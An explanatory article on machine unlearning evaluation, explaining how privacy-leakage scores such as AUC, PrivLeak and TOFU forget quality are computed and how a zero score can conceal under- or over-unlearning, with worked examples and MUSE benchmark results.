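# When privacy-leakage metrics read zero after machine unlearning, and what the zero can hide

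## What does a leakage score of zero claim about an unlearned model?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Deleting the data from the training set isn't enough, because that doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. To show that unlearning worked, developers often use a privacy-leakage score, which measures how well someone who examines the model can still tell that the removed data was used to train it. The target score is zero, which means, roughly, that a particular test found no more trace of the data than it would find in a model trained without it.

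Unlearning research uses three sets of examples. The forget set contains the training examples to remove, and the retain set contains those to keep. The holdout set contains examples of the same kind that were never used in training, for comparison. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning in language models, randomly divides BBC news articles into these three sets. If unlearning succeeds, the model should treat the forgotten articles much as it treats the holdout articles.

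### Erasure requests and the cost of retraining

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from data protection law. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), people can have an organisation erase personal data about them "without undue delay". The European Data Protection Board's report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds for a request, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, and five exceptions, such as freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. In a passage on back-up copies, the Board advises organisations to verify that an erasure has taken place and to be able to demonstrate it. Copyright gives authors and publishers a separate reason to want their work out of a model.

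Erasure is harder to demonstrate for a model than for a database. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), on AI models, the EDPB wrote that personal data from training may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to reproduce it. The Board returned to the difficulty in its July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping. According to the National Law Review's commentary *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the draft acknowledges that developers cannot easily make a model unlearn today.

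Discarding the model and training a new one from scratch on the retain set alone is certain to remove the forget set's influence. This retrained model is the standard for judging an unlearned one because it was not trained on the forget set. Anything it gets right about the forgotten examples must come from somewhere else, such as general skill or overlapping text in the retain set. In one of the *MUSE* tests, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is fan-wiki pages about them, so even a retrained model would make many correct statements about Hogwarts.

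Retraining a large model for every request is expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, and a developer would pay the full training cost each time. A cheaper exact method splits the training data into separate pieces, trains a small model on each and combines their predictions. A request then requires retraining only the small model whose piece held the data. But each small model learns from less data, which can reduce accuracy, and the saving disappears if requests are scattered across many pieces.

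Most developers of large models therefore look to approximate methods, which adjust the existing model. Three of them recur throughout the literature:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, changing the parameters so that the model predicts those examples worse.
- Fine-tuning on the retain set continues ordinary training without the forget set, in the hope that its traces fade.
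- Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of bad output and lowers their probability while holding the model near its original state.

NPO's training loss has a lower bound, so its updates weaken as the model assigns less probability to the text it is meant to forget. The loss in plain gradient ascent has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing that probability for as long as the developer runs it. None of the three methods comes with a proof that the resulting model resembles a retrained one, so developers rely heavily on tests.

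### Membership inference with ten losses

The usual test is a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether an example was in its training data. Hayes and colleagues describe it as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns the forget set and flips a coin to choose between an example from the forget set and one from outside the training data. The challenger gives the example and the unlearned model to an adversary, who knows the training and unlearning algorithms and has to say which kind of example it is.

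A simple adversary looks at the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts an example. Training lowers the loss on training examples, so a low loss suggests that an example was in the training set. Suppose an auditor measures the loss on five forget examples and five holdout examples. The invented figures below show three ways the unlearning might have gone. For simplicity, the holdout losses are the same in each.

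| Result of unlearning | Forget losses | Holdout losses | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 1.2, 1.6, 1.9, 2.4, 2.9 | 1.8, 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3 | 0.76 |
| Too much | 6.1, 6.4, 7.0, 7.7, 8.2 | 1.8, 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3 | 0 |
| Uneven | 0.3, 0.4, 2.6, 7.0, 8.2 | 1.8, 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3 | 0.5 |

For the model that forgot too little, the adversary might answer "forget set" whenever the loss is below 2.0. This rule correctly labels three of the five forget examples, a true-positive rate of 0.6, and mislabels one of the five holdout examples, a false-positive rate of 0.2. Raising the threshold to 2.5 increases the two rates to 0.8 and 0.4, and lowering it to 1.7 reduces them to 0.4 and 0. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, on which the two rates are equal.

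The area under that curve, the AUC, summarizes it in one number and can be computed without drawing the curve. It equals the chance that a random forget example scores above a random holdout example, where a lower loss counts as a higher score. Five forget examples and five holdout examples make 25 pairs. The forget losses of 1.2 and 1.6 are lower than all five holdout losses, 1.9 is lower than four, 2.4 is lower than three, and 2.9 is lower than two. The forget example therefore scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.76.

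When the model has forgotten too much, every forget loss is higher than every holdout loss. The forget examples have the lower loss in none of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0. An adversary can still identify the forget set by reversing the rule and answering "forget set" whenever the loss is above 4, which catches all five forget examples and misclassifies no holdout example. Reversing a score always changes an AUC of *a* to 1 − *a*, so an AUC of 0 reveals as much as an AUC of 1, and the ranking reveals nothing at 0.5. Anyone who knows the unlearning algorithm can find the right direction by running it on their own model and seeing which way the losses move.

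Lee and colleagues call these two failures under-unlearning, where the model still fits the forget set better than unseen data, and over-unlearning, where it fits the forget set worse. Their example of the harm is a patient whose record a hospital removes from a diagnostic model. An outsider who can tell that the record was once used to train the model can connect the patient with the disease, whether the evidence is an unusually low loss or an unusually high one.

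### A guarantee that covers every test

An AUC describes one score on one set of examples. A stronger statement compares the unlearned model with the retrained model directly and covers every test at once. Starting weights and the order of the data vary from run to run, so retraining twice on the same data gives different models. The statement therefore has to compare the probability distribution of models that unlearning might produce with the distribution that retraining might produce.

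Write U for the unlearned model and R for the retrained one, both random. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every forget set and every collection S of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ  and  Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ.

No kind of outcome is more than e^ε times as likely under one procedure as under the other, apart from a small allowance δ. When ε and δ are both 0, each kind of outcome has the same probability under both procedures. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use a slightly looser version, which allows any fixed training procedure that uses only the retain set to replace ordinary retraining.

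The definition limits every attack, even though it doesn't mention attacks, because any test amounts to a choice of S, the set of models for which the tester answers "unlearned". Suppose δ is 0 and a tester wrongly gives that answer for 5% of retrained models. If ε is 0, the tester can recognise at most 5% of unlearned models, which is no better than guessing. The limit rises to about 5.5% at ε = 0.1 and 13.6% at ε = 1. At ε = 3, the second inequality sets the limit at about 95%, so the guarantee protects little.

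Such a guarantee comes from a mathematical proof about the algorithm. Most proofs require a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, and only a handful cover the non-convex losses of deep networks. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set have no such proof, and both did badly when Sarmasarkar and colleagues used attacks to estimate how large ε must be.

### Three claims behind one number

A leakage score of zero can mean three things. The weakest claim is that one attack failed, because the attack's score, on the examples tested, separated the forget set from the holdout set no better than it would have on a retrained model. A stronger claim is that no attack can succeed, whatever the adversary computes. The strongest is that the data no longer influences the model, which is now as good as a retrained one.

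If no attack can succeed, this one will fail too, sampling luck aside, but its failure doesn't show that every other attack would fail. In the table's uneven model, two of the forget losses beat all five holdout losses, two beat none, and the middle one beats two and ties with one, which counts as half. That is 12.5 wins out of 25, an AUC of exactly 0.5. A score that measures distance from 0.5 would therefore be zero, even though an adversary could use the same ten losses to identify four of the five forget examples with no false positives, by answering "forget set" for any loss below 1 or above 5.

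Hayes and colleagues argue that when an attack is far from the best available, we learn little from its failure about whether unlearning worked. In its Opinion, the EDPB likewise told national authorities that a model's success against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". A failed attack is still some evidence, and the stronger the attack, the better the evidence, so developers do learn something by trying the strongest known attacks.

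A claim of "no attack" must also specify what the attacker can access. An output filter may stop users from extracting personal data through queries without stopping someone who has the model's parameters, and the Board wants any assessment of anonymity to consider direct access as well. Even flawless retraining does not protect against an attacker who kept a copy of the original model, because that copy still contains the data. The claim therefore makes sense only for attacks that use the unlearned model alone.

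Forgotten examples can still influence a model when nobody can pick them out. Suppose the forget set is made up of a clinic's patient notes, and the holdout set is other notes from the same clinic. Training on the forget set taught the model the clinic's abbreviations, which lowered its loss on both sets. If unlearning then makes the model treat the two sets identically, no adversary can tell which patients were in the training data. But the abbreviations remain in the model, so its loss on both sets is lower than that of a model retrained without any of the clinic's notes.

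The (ε, δ) definition would expose this case because it compares the unlearned model with the retrained one, and their losses on the clinic's holdout notes would differ. Satisfying the definition with ε and δ at 0 is a much stronger result than a single AUC can establish, because it means that the influence is gone and that any attack on the unlearned model would work equally well on a retrained one.

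Several groups have to act on these claims. Researchers use leakage scores to rank methods. Organisations that hold personal data need evidence to show regulators, and the EDPB advises authorities to check an organisation's files for reports on who tested a model, how, how thoroughly, and with what results. An authority that finds unlawful processing may order the erasure of the whole training set or the model itself if lesser steps are not possible. The people whose data is at stake can seldom test the model themselves.

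The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) judges anonymity by likelihood, and its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), now out for consultation, take the same approach. Under the Board's standard, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant "for any data subject". An average over a forget set cannot show that a model meets this standard, because the standard applies to each person individually.

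## How are the common leakage scores computed, and what does zero mean on each?

Zero means different things on different leakage scales. A PrivLeak score of zero means an attack gets the same result on the unlearned model as on a retrained one. A raw AUC of zero means the attack's ranking separates the forget set perfectly. On TOFU's forget quality, zero is the worst possible score. To interpret any of these scores, it helps to know what a retrained model would get.

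### Counting the forget examples that still look like training data

For image classifiers, researchers often count how many forget examples an attack still labels as training data. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual recipe. The auditor collects the model's confidence on equal numbers of retain examples and unseen test examples. A simple classifier learns to tell the two groups apart from those confidences. The auditor then runs the classifier on the forget set and counts the examples that it labels as training data, the true positives (TP):

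leakage = TP / |forget set|

*Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports "MIA-efficacy", the share of forget examples that a membership inference attack (MIA) labels as *not* being training data. An MIA-efficacy of 100% means the attack labels none of the forget examples as training data, which is a leakage score of zero.

A model retrained without the removed data can still have a leakage far above zero. Shi and colleagues retrained an image classifier without 5,000 of the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attack labelled 4,346 of those 5,000 pictures as training data, so the retrained model's leakage was 4,346 / 5,000 = 86.9% and its efficacy only 13.1%.

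This is because most unseen pictures are easy to classify. The retrained model correctly classified 91.4% of the forget pictures and 91.8% of the test pictures, presumably with high confidence in most cases. A classifier that uses high confidence to identify training data will therefore label most pictures in both sets as training data. The false positives among the test pictures would reveal the problem, but the formula includes only the forget set.

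When the forget set is a random sample like this one, a leakage of zero is a bad sign, because the model would lack confidence on all 5,000 forget pictures, including the 4,346 on which a retrained model looks confident. Anyone could then identify the forget pictures by comparing the model's confidence on them with its confidence on ordinary test pictures.

Zero is the right target when the forget set is an entire class. A model retrained without any pictures of dogs hasn't learned to label pictures "dog", so its confidence in the correct label is close to zero. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports leakage for one CIFAR-10 class of 99.08% in the original model and 0 in the retrained one. But the score can't go below zero, so a model that suppresses the class more than retraining does also scores 0. One method tested in the paper, which trains the model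 on random wrong labels for the forget set, also scored 0, but the resulting model's accuracy on test pictures from the other nine classes was 82.2%, compared with 95.2% for the retrained model.

The literature doesn't agree on which direction is good. Shi and colleagues mark the score "lower is better" in one table and "higher is better" in another, with the same values for the same models. The choice matters a great deal, as four of their CIFAR-10 results show:

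| Model | Leakage (TP share) | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| SalUn (random labels, changing only selected weights) | 57.6% | 96.3% |
| Bad Teacher (imitates a corrupted model on the forget set) | 87.2% | 99.2% |
| Gradient ascent, one pass | 98.8% | 99.4% |

The ranking depends on which value of this score counts as best. SalUn wins of all the methods compared if lower is better. Gradient ascent ties for first if higher is better, although it has hardly changed the model. Bad Teacher comes first if the aim is to match the retrained model, with a gap of 0.3 percentage points. Yet it still classifies 99.2% of the forget pictures correctly, nearly eight points more than the retrained model does, so a method can come close to a zero gap on this score and still leave an obvious trace of the data.

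Jia and colleagues wrote early on that, for all of their metrics, a good method should score close to the retrained model and a higher value is not necessarily better. But in the same list they describe a higher MIA-efficacy as a sign that the model holds less information about the forget set, and some later papers rely on that reading.

*Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an efficacy of 0.99 after making a model forget the aquarium fish in CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, and concludes that its method effectively removes the information. The stated aim is to lower performance on the forget set as far as possible, which makes sense for offensive or biased material, and 0.99 meets that aim. The score is harder to interpret for privacy. The model's task was to recognise broad groups such as "fish", and a model retrained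 without aquarium fish would still learn from four other kinds of fish. The retrained model would probably recognise some aquarium fish with confidence, so its efficacy would be below 0.99.

Zhao and Triantafillou (2024), in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, fix the direction by scoring only the distance from the retrained model. Their ToW-MIA ("tug of war") multiplies three terms:

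ToW-MIA = (1 − gap in MIA-efficacy) × (1 − gap in retain accuracy) × (1 − gap in test accuracy)

Each gap is an absolute difference, so overshooting lowers the score as much as under-unlearning does, and the best score is 1. With the figures from Shi and colleagues, SalUn scores 0.707 × 0.992 × 1 = 0.70. A model with 100% efficacy would have a gap of 86.9 points and could score at most 0.13.

### Raw AUC

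The AUC accounts for the missing false positives by comparing the forget set directly with the holdout set. It runs from 0 to 1, and a retrained model scores about 0.5 if the two sets are alike. Doubling the AUC's distance from 0.5 can turn it into a leakage score where zero is best. The three models in the ten-loss example, with AUCs of 0.76, 0 and 0.5, would then score 0.52, 1 and 0.

Papers often print the raw AUC instead, with an arrow indicating that lower is better. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) does this, even though it gives 0.50 as the ideal in the same sentence. The arrow doesn't affect the ranking in the paper's experiments, because every audited model scored above 0.5. After a random tenth of CIFAR-10 was removed, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.501 and the paper's method, SRAGU, had 0.522. But the arrow would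 rank a model with an AUC of 0.30 above the retrained one, even though an attacker could reverse the score and get an AUC of 0.70.

### PrivLeak

PrivLeak is the privacy score in the *MUSE* benchmark. Lee and colleagues built the comparison with a retrained model into the formula:

PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

Both AUCs use the Min-K% Prob attack, which uses only the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model found least likely. With K set to 20, it averages the log-probabilities of the 100 least likely tokens in a 500-token article. An unfamiliar article usually contains some tokens with very low probabilities, and training on the article raises those probabilities.

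Lee and colleagues orient the AUC in the opposite direction from the previous section. Theirs is close to 0 for the original model, which fits the forget set well, and it rises as the model forgets. A negative PrivLeak therefore indicates under-unlearning and a positive one over-unlearning. On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47, which fixes the whole scale:

| AUC of the unlearned model | Calculation | PrivLeak |
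|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0 − 0.47) / 0.47 | −100% |
| 0.47 | (0.47 − 0.47) / 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.47) / 0.47 | +6.4% |
| 1 | (1 − 0.47) / 0.47 | +113% |

The original model scored −99.8%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.001. The formula divides by the baseline, so the two ends of the scale are unequal and the size of a score depends partly on how the AUC is oriented. If Lee and colleagues had oriented it the other way, the retrained model's AUC would have been 0.53, and the original model would have scored +88.5% for the same leak.

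A model passes if its PrivLeak lies between −5% and +5%. With a baseline AUC of 0.47, that band covers AUCs from about 0.447 to 0.494. An attack that performs exactly at chance, with an AUC of 0.5, falls just outside the band and would count as evidence of slight over-unlearning.

There is still a good argument for using 0.47. The random split may, by chance, have left the forget articles slightly more predictable than the holdout articles for any model, and subtracting the baseline removes this advantage, which has nothing to do with training. (The two sets can also differ for reasons other than chance, which moves the baseline further.) But some of the distance from 0.5 may come from the particular retraining run. If a second run gave an AUC of 0.50, that model would fail the test despite never having seen the forget set. The published results give one PrivLeak value for each method, with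 no error bars, so readers can't tell how often this would happen.

### The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate

An AUC takes every threshold into account, including those at which the attacker would wrongly flag half the non-training examples as training data. Someone who wants to show that a particular record was in the training data needs a threshold that produces few false positives. Partohaghighi and colleagues therefore also set the threshold so that only 1% of the non-training examples exceed it, and report the share of forget examples that do. This share ranges from 0 to 1, and random guessing gives 0.01.

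The audit used up to 5,000 examples of each kind. At full size, 50 non-training examples exceed the threshold. On the retrained model the true-positive rate was 0.012, or 60 forget examples, which is close to chance. On the SRAGU model it was 0.082, or 410 forget examples. An attacker who guessed that every example above the threshold was a forget example would be right in 410 of 460 cases, or 89%. That proportion would be much lower if forget examples were rare in the pool. Judged by AUC, however, the SRAGU model looks almost as good as the retrained one, at 0.522 versus 0.501.

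The two numbers suggest that some of the forgetting went too far. If the attacker flagged those 460 examples and ranked the rest at random, the AUC would be about 0.536. The actual AUC was 0.522, so among the remaining examples the forget set must have looked slightly less familiar than the unseen data. Some caution is warranted, because one of the paper's tables lists the retrained model's distance from itself as 0.112, when by the paper's own definition it must be zero.

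Partohaghighi and colleagues also mark this rate "lower is better", so, taken literally, the best score is 0. To reach it, none of 5,000 forget examples could exceed a threshold that 50 of 5,000 unseen examples exceed. If the model treated forget examples like unseen ones, about 50 would exceed it by chance, so a zero would be strong evidence that the model treats the forget set differently. Under-unlearning can raise the rate from 0.01 to as high as 1, but overshoot can lower it only from 0.01 to 0, a small drop that a reader could easily mistake for an improvement.

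### TOFU's forget quality

TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues published in 2024, contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 authors. The authors are invented, so a model can have learned about them only from the benchmark's training data. With the largest forget set, the model has to forget 10% of the authors, or 400 questions.

The privacy score starts from a "truth ratio" for each question. This is the model's average probability for several wrong answers divided by its probability for a reworded correct answer, with both adjusted for length. If the wrong answers average 0.15 and the correct one gets 0.60, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests that the model has learned the answer. A model that had never been trained on text about the author would have little basis for favoring the correct answer, so its ratio would tend to be closer to 1.

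Forget quality compares the truth ratios from the unlearned model with those from the retrained model on the same questions. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap D between the two cumulative distributions. A gap of 0.10 means that, at some cut-off, the share of questions below it differs by 10 percentage points between the models, or 40 questions out of 400. The score is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. With 400 questions for each model, the standard approximation gives:

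| Largest gap D | Forget quality (p-value) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.037 |
| 0.20 | 0.0000002 |

The retrained model scores 1 when compared with itself. A second retrained model would normally score high, but not exactly 1, because two training runs never give quite the same probabilities. Zero is the worst score and means that the test found overwhelming evidence of a difference. A model can fail because its truth ratios are too high or too low. A high score does not prove that the models match, because a test on few questions can miss a real difference.

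TOFU and MUSE are still in regular use. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) call them standard benchmarks for language-model unlearning and test their method on both in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*.

### Overshoot, retrained models and uncertainty

The scores that reliably penalise overshoot need a retrained model for comparison. Researchers can train one because their benchmarks are small. For *MUSE*, for instance, Lee and colleagues start from a general model that has seen none of the articles and train it further on the retain set alone, rather than training a language model from scratch. A company that wants to check a large commercial model usually has no retrained model to compare it with. It can still measure how far an AUC lies from 0.5, but this penalises overshoot only if the forget set and the holdout set were alike to begin with.

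Forget quality is the only score whose formula accounts for uncertainty, because it is a p-value and so depends on the number of questions. For the other scores, researchers have to add an estimate of uncertainty themselves. Partohaghighi and colleagues give standard deviations over five random seeds, and Zhao and Triantafillou give 95% confidence intervals over three runs, such as 0.880 ± 0.032 for fine-tuning in one CIFAR-100 experiment. Both describe how much the result varies when the experiment is repeated. Someone judging a single unlearned model also needs to know how much its score might change with a different sample of forget and holdout examples.

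| Score | Scale | Retrained model's value | Penalises overshoot? | Needs a retrained model? | Uncertainty estimate in the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP / forget set (100% minus MIA-efficacy) | 0 to 100% | 86.9% for random CIFAR-10 pictures, 0 for a whole class | Only as a gap from the retrained value | Not to compute it, but to interpret it | No |
| Raw AUC | 0 to 1 | About 0.5 | Only as a distance from 0.5 | No, if forget and holdout data match | No |
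| PrivLeak | −100% to +113% when the baseline is 0.47 | 0 by definition | Yes | Yes | No |
| True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 0 to 1 | About 0.01 | No, if lower counts as better | No, if forget and holdout data match | No |
| TOFU forget quality | 0 to 1, with 0 the worst | 1 against itself | Yes | Yes | Partly: it reflects the number of questions, but not differences between training runs |

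## How can forgetting go too far and still be scored as zero leakage?

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget examples, and nothing in the procedure stops it when that loss reaches the level of unseen data. It also pushes harder as the loss rises. If a classifier gives the correct answer a probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*, and gradient ascent pushes down the correct answer's raw score with a force proportional to 1 − *p*. A well-learned example with a loss of 0.1 has a *p* of 0.90, so the force is about 0.1 and forgetting starts slowly. If unseen data has a loss of 1.0, then by the time the example reaches that level, *p* has fallen to 0.37 and the force has risen to 0.63, more than six times its initial value. At a loss of 6, *p* is about 0.002 and the force is nearly 1.

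NPO shrinks its updates as the model moves away from the original, but it takes nothing else into account. It multiplies the gradient-ascent update by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β), where *r* is the probability that the model now gives the answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as *r* falls. *MUSE* sets β to 0.1, so the multiplier for the example above is still 0.96 at a loss of 1.0 and 0.71 at a loss of 6. The formula doesn't include the loss on unseen data, so NPO can overshoot too.

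### A threshold on one side only

Suppose a classifier's losses are near 0.1 on the retain examples and near 1.0 on unseen test examples, with little spread in either group. An auditor builds an attack from these two groups, as in the usual recipe for image classifiers, and it labels anything with a loss below 0.5 as training data. Gradient ascent then drives the losses of 100 forget examples from 0.1 up to 6. At four points along the way, the auditor would find the following:

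| Forget losses | Forget examples flagged as training data | AUC (low loss scores high) | A rule that finds the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0.1 | 100 of 100 | 1 | Loss below 0.5 (also flags retain examples) |
| Near 0.6 | 0 of 100 | 1 | Loss between 0.5 and 0.8 |
| Near 1.0 | 0 of 100 | About 0.5 | None based on the loss |
| Near 6 | 0 of 100 | 0 | Loss above 4 |

The attack reports zero leakage in each of the last three rows, but that result is correct only for the model with forget losses near 1.0. At 0.6, the model still fits the forget examples better than the test examples. At 6, the forget losses are so unusually high that the rule "loss above 4" identifies all 100 examples. The attack misses them because it treats every high loss as a sign that the model never saw the example, even though an ordinary unseen example doesn't have a loss of 6.

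*PRUNE* (2025), which removes data by patching a trained network, uses this kind of scoring. It measures recall, which is the same share of flagged forget examples, and counts lower recall as better. The patched network scores better than retraining, which doesn't reduce the attack's success much because the removed data resembles the data that stays. *PRUNE* treats this as an advantage because patching gives "a more observable and verifiable forgetting effect" than retraining.

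A visible change in the model's behavior can be useful. People who ask a company to delete their data would like evidence that it did so, and a well-retrained model may behave much as the old one did on their records. But anyone else who can query the model can see the same change and conclude that the records were once in the training data. If the aim is to hide that fact, a method that leaves the model recalling less of the records than a retrained model would has probably removed too much.

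A scale can also hide overshoot because it has no values for it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, give each example a membership score between 1, where the model still fits the example fully, and 0, where it relies purely on generalisation, as it would for unseen data. An example that the model fits worse than unseen data can't score below 0. (The word "over-unlearning" needs some care here. Wang and colleagues use it for damage to the retained data, which can occur with or without overshoot on the forget set.)

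### Most methods in MUSE land at one extreme or the other

PrivLeak can register overshoot, and *MUSE* shows how common it is. Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on two seven-billion-parameter language models. For the news articles they used LLaMA-2 7B, which Meta had released before the articles appeared. For the Harry Potter novels they used ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data doesn't contain the books. They then trained each model on the forget and retain sets together for five epochs, or passes through the data, to produce the original models for unlearning.

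Six of the eight methods come from running gradient ascent and NPO either alone or with one of two additions meant to protect the model's other abilities. One addition continues ordinary training on the retain set, and the other penalises the model for drifting from the original model's predictions on that set. The other two methods first overtrain a copy of the model on the forget set. The task-vector method then subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original model, while Who's Harry Potter (WHP) shifts each next-word prediction away from the overtrained copy's.

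*MUSE* measures utility by how well the model answers questions about the retain set. Unlearning stops at the first epoch where utility falls below the retrained model's, or after ten epochs if it never does. For the task-vector method and WHP, a similar utility rule sets the strength of the change. The news results are below, with AUCs calculated from PrivLeak and the retrained model's AUC of 0.47. *MUSE* orients the AUC so that it rises as the model forgets.

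| Model | Epochs | PrivLeak | Implied AUC | Knowledge of the forget set | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | −99.8 | 0.001 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | – | 0 | 0.47 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 5.2 | 0.494 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 7 | 108.1 | 0.978 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent + drift penalty | 10 | −96.1 | 0.018 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 1 | 24.4 | 0.585 | 0 | 0 |
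| NPO + retain training | 10 | 105.8 | 0.967 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO + drift penalty | 10 | −95.8 | 0.020 | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| Task vector | – | −99.8 | 0.001 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| WHP | – | 109.6 | 0.985 | 21.2 | 28.3 |

Three methods barely reduced the leak, and three replaced it with one in the opposite direction. After gradient ascent with retain training, an attacker who sees one forgotten article and one unseen article can guess that the stranger-looking one is the forgotten one, and will be right 97.8% of the time. The original model gave away slightly more, but an organisation that used this method to hide who was in its training data would have gained almost nothing. (The preprint's table labels WHP's 109.6 as under-unlearning, which must be a slip, since a positive score indicates overshoot.)

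A model can overshoot and still retain more of the content than a retrained model does. NPO with retain training has a PrivLeak of 105.8, yet it scores 54.6 on questions about the forgotten articles, against 33.1 for the retrained model. It assigns abnormally low probability to the articles' wording but can still reproduce many of their facts. A person named in one of those articles would have reason to object both that the model can still give out the facts and that it reveals the article was in its training data.

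*GUARD* (2025), which restricts what a model can write as it generates text, reports a similar PrivLeak of 109.6 on the same news articles. The paper calls this relatively high but comparable to other methods, and repeats earlier advice to interpret PrivLeak cautiously on this corpus because the articles are time-dependent. The caution is fair, but the comparison is a weak defence because the other methods also overshoot. If the baseline is still 0.47, GUARD's score implies an AUC of 0.985.

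### A destroyed model beside the pass band

Plain gradient ascent has the best PrivLeak score of the eight methods on the news data. Its score of 5.2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.47 × 1.052 = 0.494. The pass band ends at 5, or an AUC of 0.4935, so the model missed it by about 0.001. It also scored 0 on knowledge of the forget set and on reproducing the articles' text, where lower is better. The model's utility is 0, but a reader who looked only at the three columns that concern the data owner would rank it first.

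The model scores well because it no longer predicts any text properly. PrivLeak depends on whether the model assigns forgotten articles a higher or lower probability than unseen ones. If it assigns all text about the same low probability, the attack can barely tell the two sets apart, and the AUC ends up near 0.5. An AUC of 0.5 gives a PrivLeak of +6.4% with the baseline of 0.47, and would give exactly 0 with a baseline of 0.5. Random assignment to the forget and holdout sets should bring the baseline close to 0.5, so a careful benchmark gives a useless model a nearly perfect score. This only happens when the collapse is thorough. Plain NPO also has a utility of 0 but has a PrivLeak of 24.4, so its losses still differ somewhat between the two sets.

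*MUSE*'s stopping rule couldn't have prevented this, because it checks utility only at the end of each epoch, and one epoch was enough to destroy the model. The rule is also hard to reconcile with some of the reported epoch counts. On the Harry Potter corpus, the original model's utility (66.9) is already below the retrained model's (74.5), so a method would have to improve the model to get past the first epoch. Yet the two methods with a drift penalty ran for five and four epochs and finished with utilities of 37.2 and 44.6.

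No method passed on the Harry Potter corpus. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO again ended with a utility of 0, but this time their PrivLeak scores were −25.0 and −24.3, which suggests that the baseline was well away from 0.5. The other scores ranged from −57.5 for the task-vector method to 56.5 for WHP. Whether a collapsed model scores well on PrivLeak therefore depends on how well the forget and holdout data matched to begin with.

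The preprint is inconsistent about gradient ascent. Its text lists gradient ascent among the methods that consistently overshoot, with an AUC above 0.7, but its table implies 0.494. The same sentence pairs "GA" (gradient ascent) with "NPO_GDR" (NPO with retain training) and describes both as "without regularizers", which is wrong for NPO_GDR. The AUC claim would make sense if "GA" were a slip for gradient ascent with retain training, whose AUC was about 0.98. The abstract of the conference version, presented in April 2025, still includes the claim that "only one algorithm does not lead to severe privacy leakage". In the preprint's table, the only method that comes close to fitting that claim is plain gradient ascent on the news data, which left the model with no utility.

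A later test agrees better with the table than with the text. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) reports a PrivLeak of 20.14 for plain gradient ascent on the news, again with a utility of 0. With the same baseline, that would be an AUC of 0.565. The gap between 5.2 and 20.14 may come from the training run or from the attack. Lee and colleagues' public code, for instance, offers six attack scores and by default uses the least likely 40% of tokens. Either way, two equally useless models differ by 15 points, which is a reason not to read much into either number.

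*GROM* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method, reports the same problem with memorisation scores. On *MUSE*, several of its baselines reach zero memorisation of the forget set, but only by sharply reducing performance on the retain set. Utility falls to 0.00 with gradient ascent and to 0.13 with GradDiff, a related method. *GROM* ranks methods by a combined final score, which makes it harder for a badly damaged model to rank first.

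### Choosing the moment when the score passes zero

PrivLeak can be misleading even when the model hasn't collapsed. On the news data, gradient ascent with retain training moved PrivLeak from −99.8 to 108.1 over seven epochs. If the score changed gradually, it passed through zero, and a developer who saved the model often enough could pick a checkpoint from near that point and publish a score close to 0.

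That might be a good choice. In the example with 100 forget examples, the losses all move together, and stopping when they reach 1.0 gives exactly the model the developer wants. But the losses in a real forget set don't move together, and the AUC can also reach its target when some examples overshoot and others are under-unlearned, as in the uneven model from the ten-loss example.

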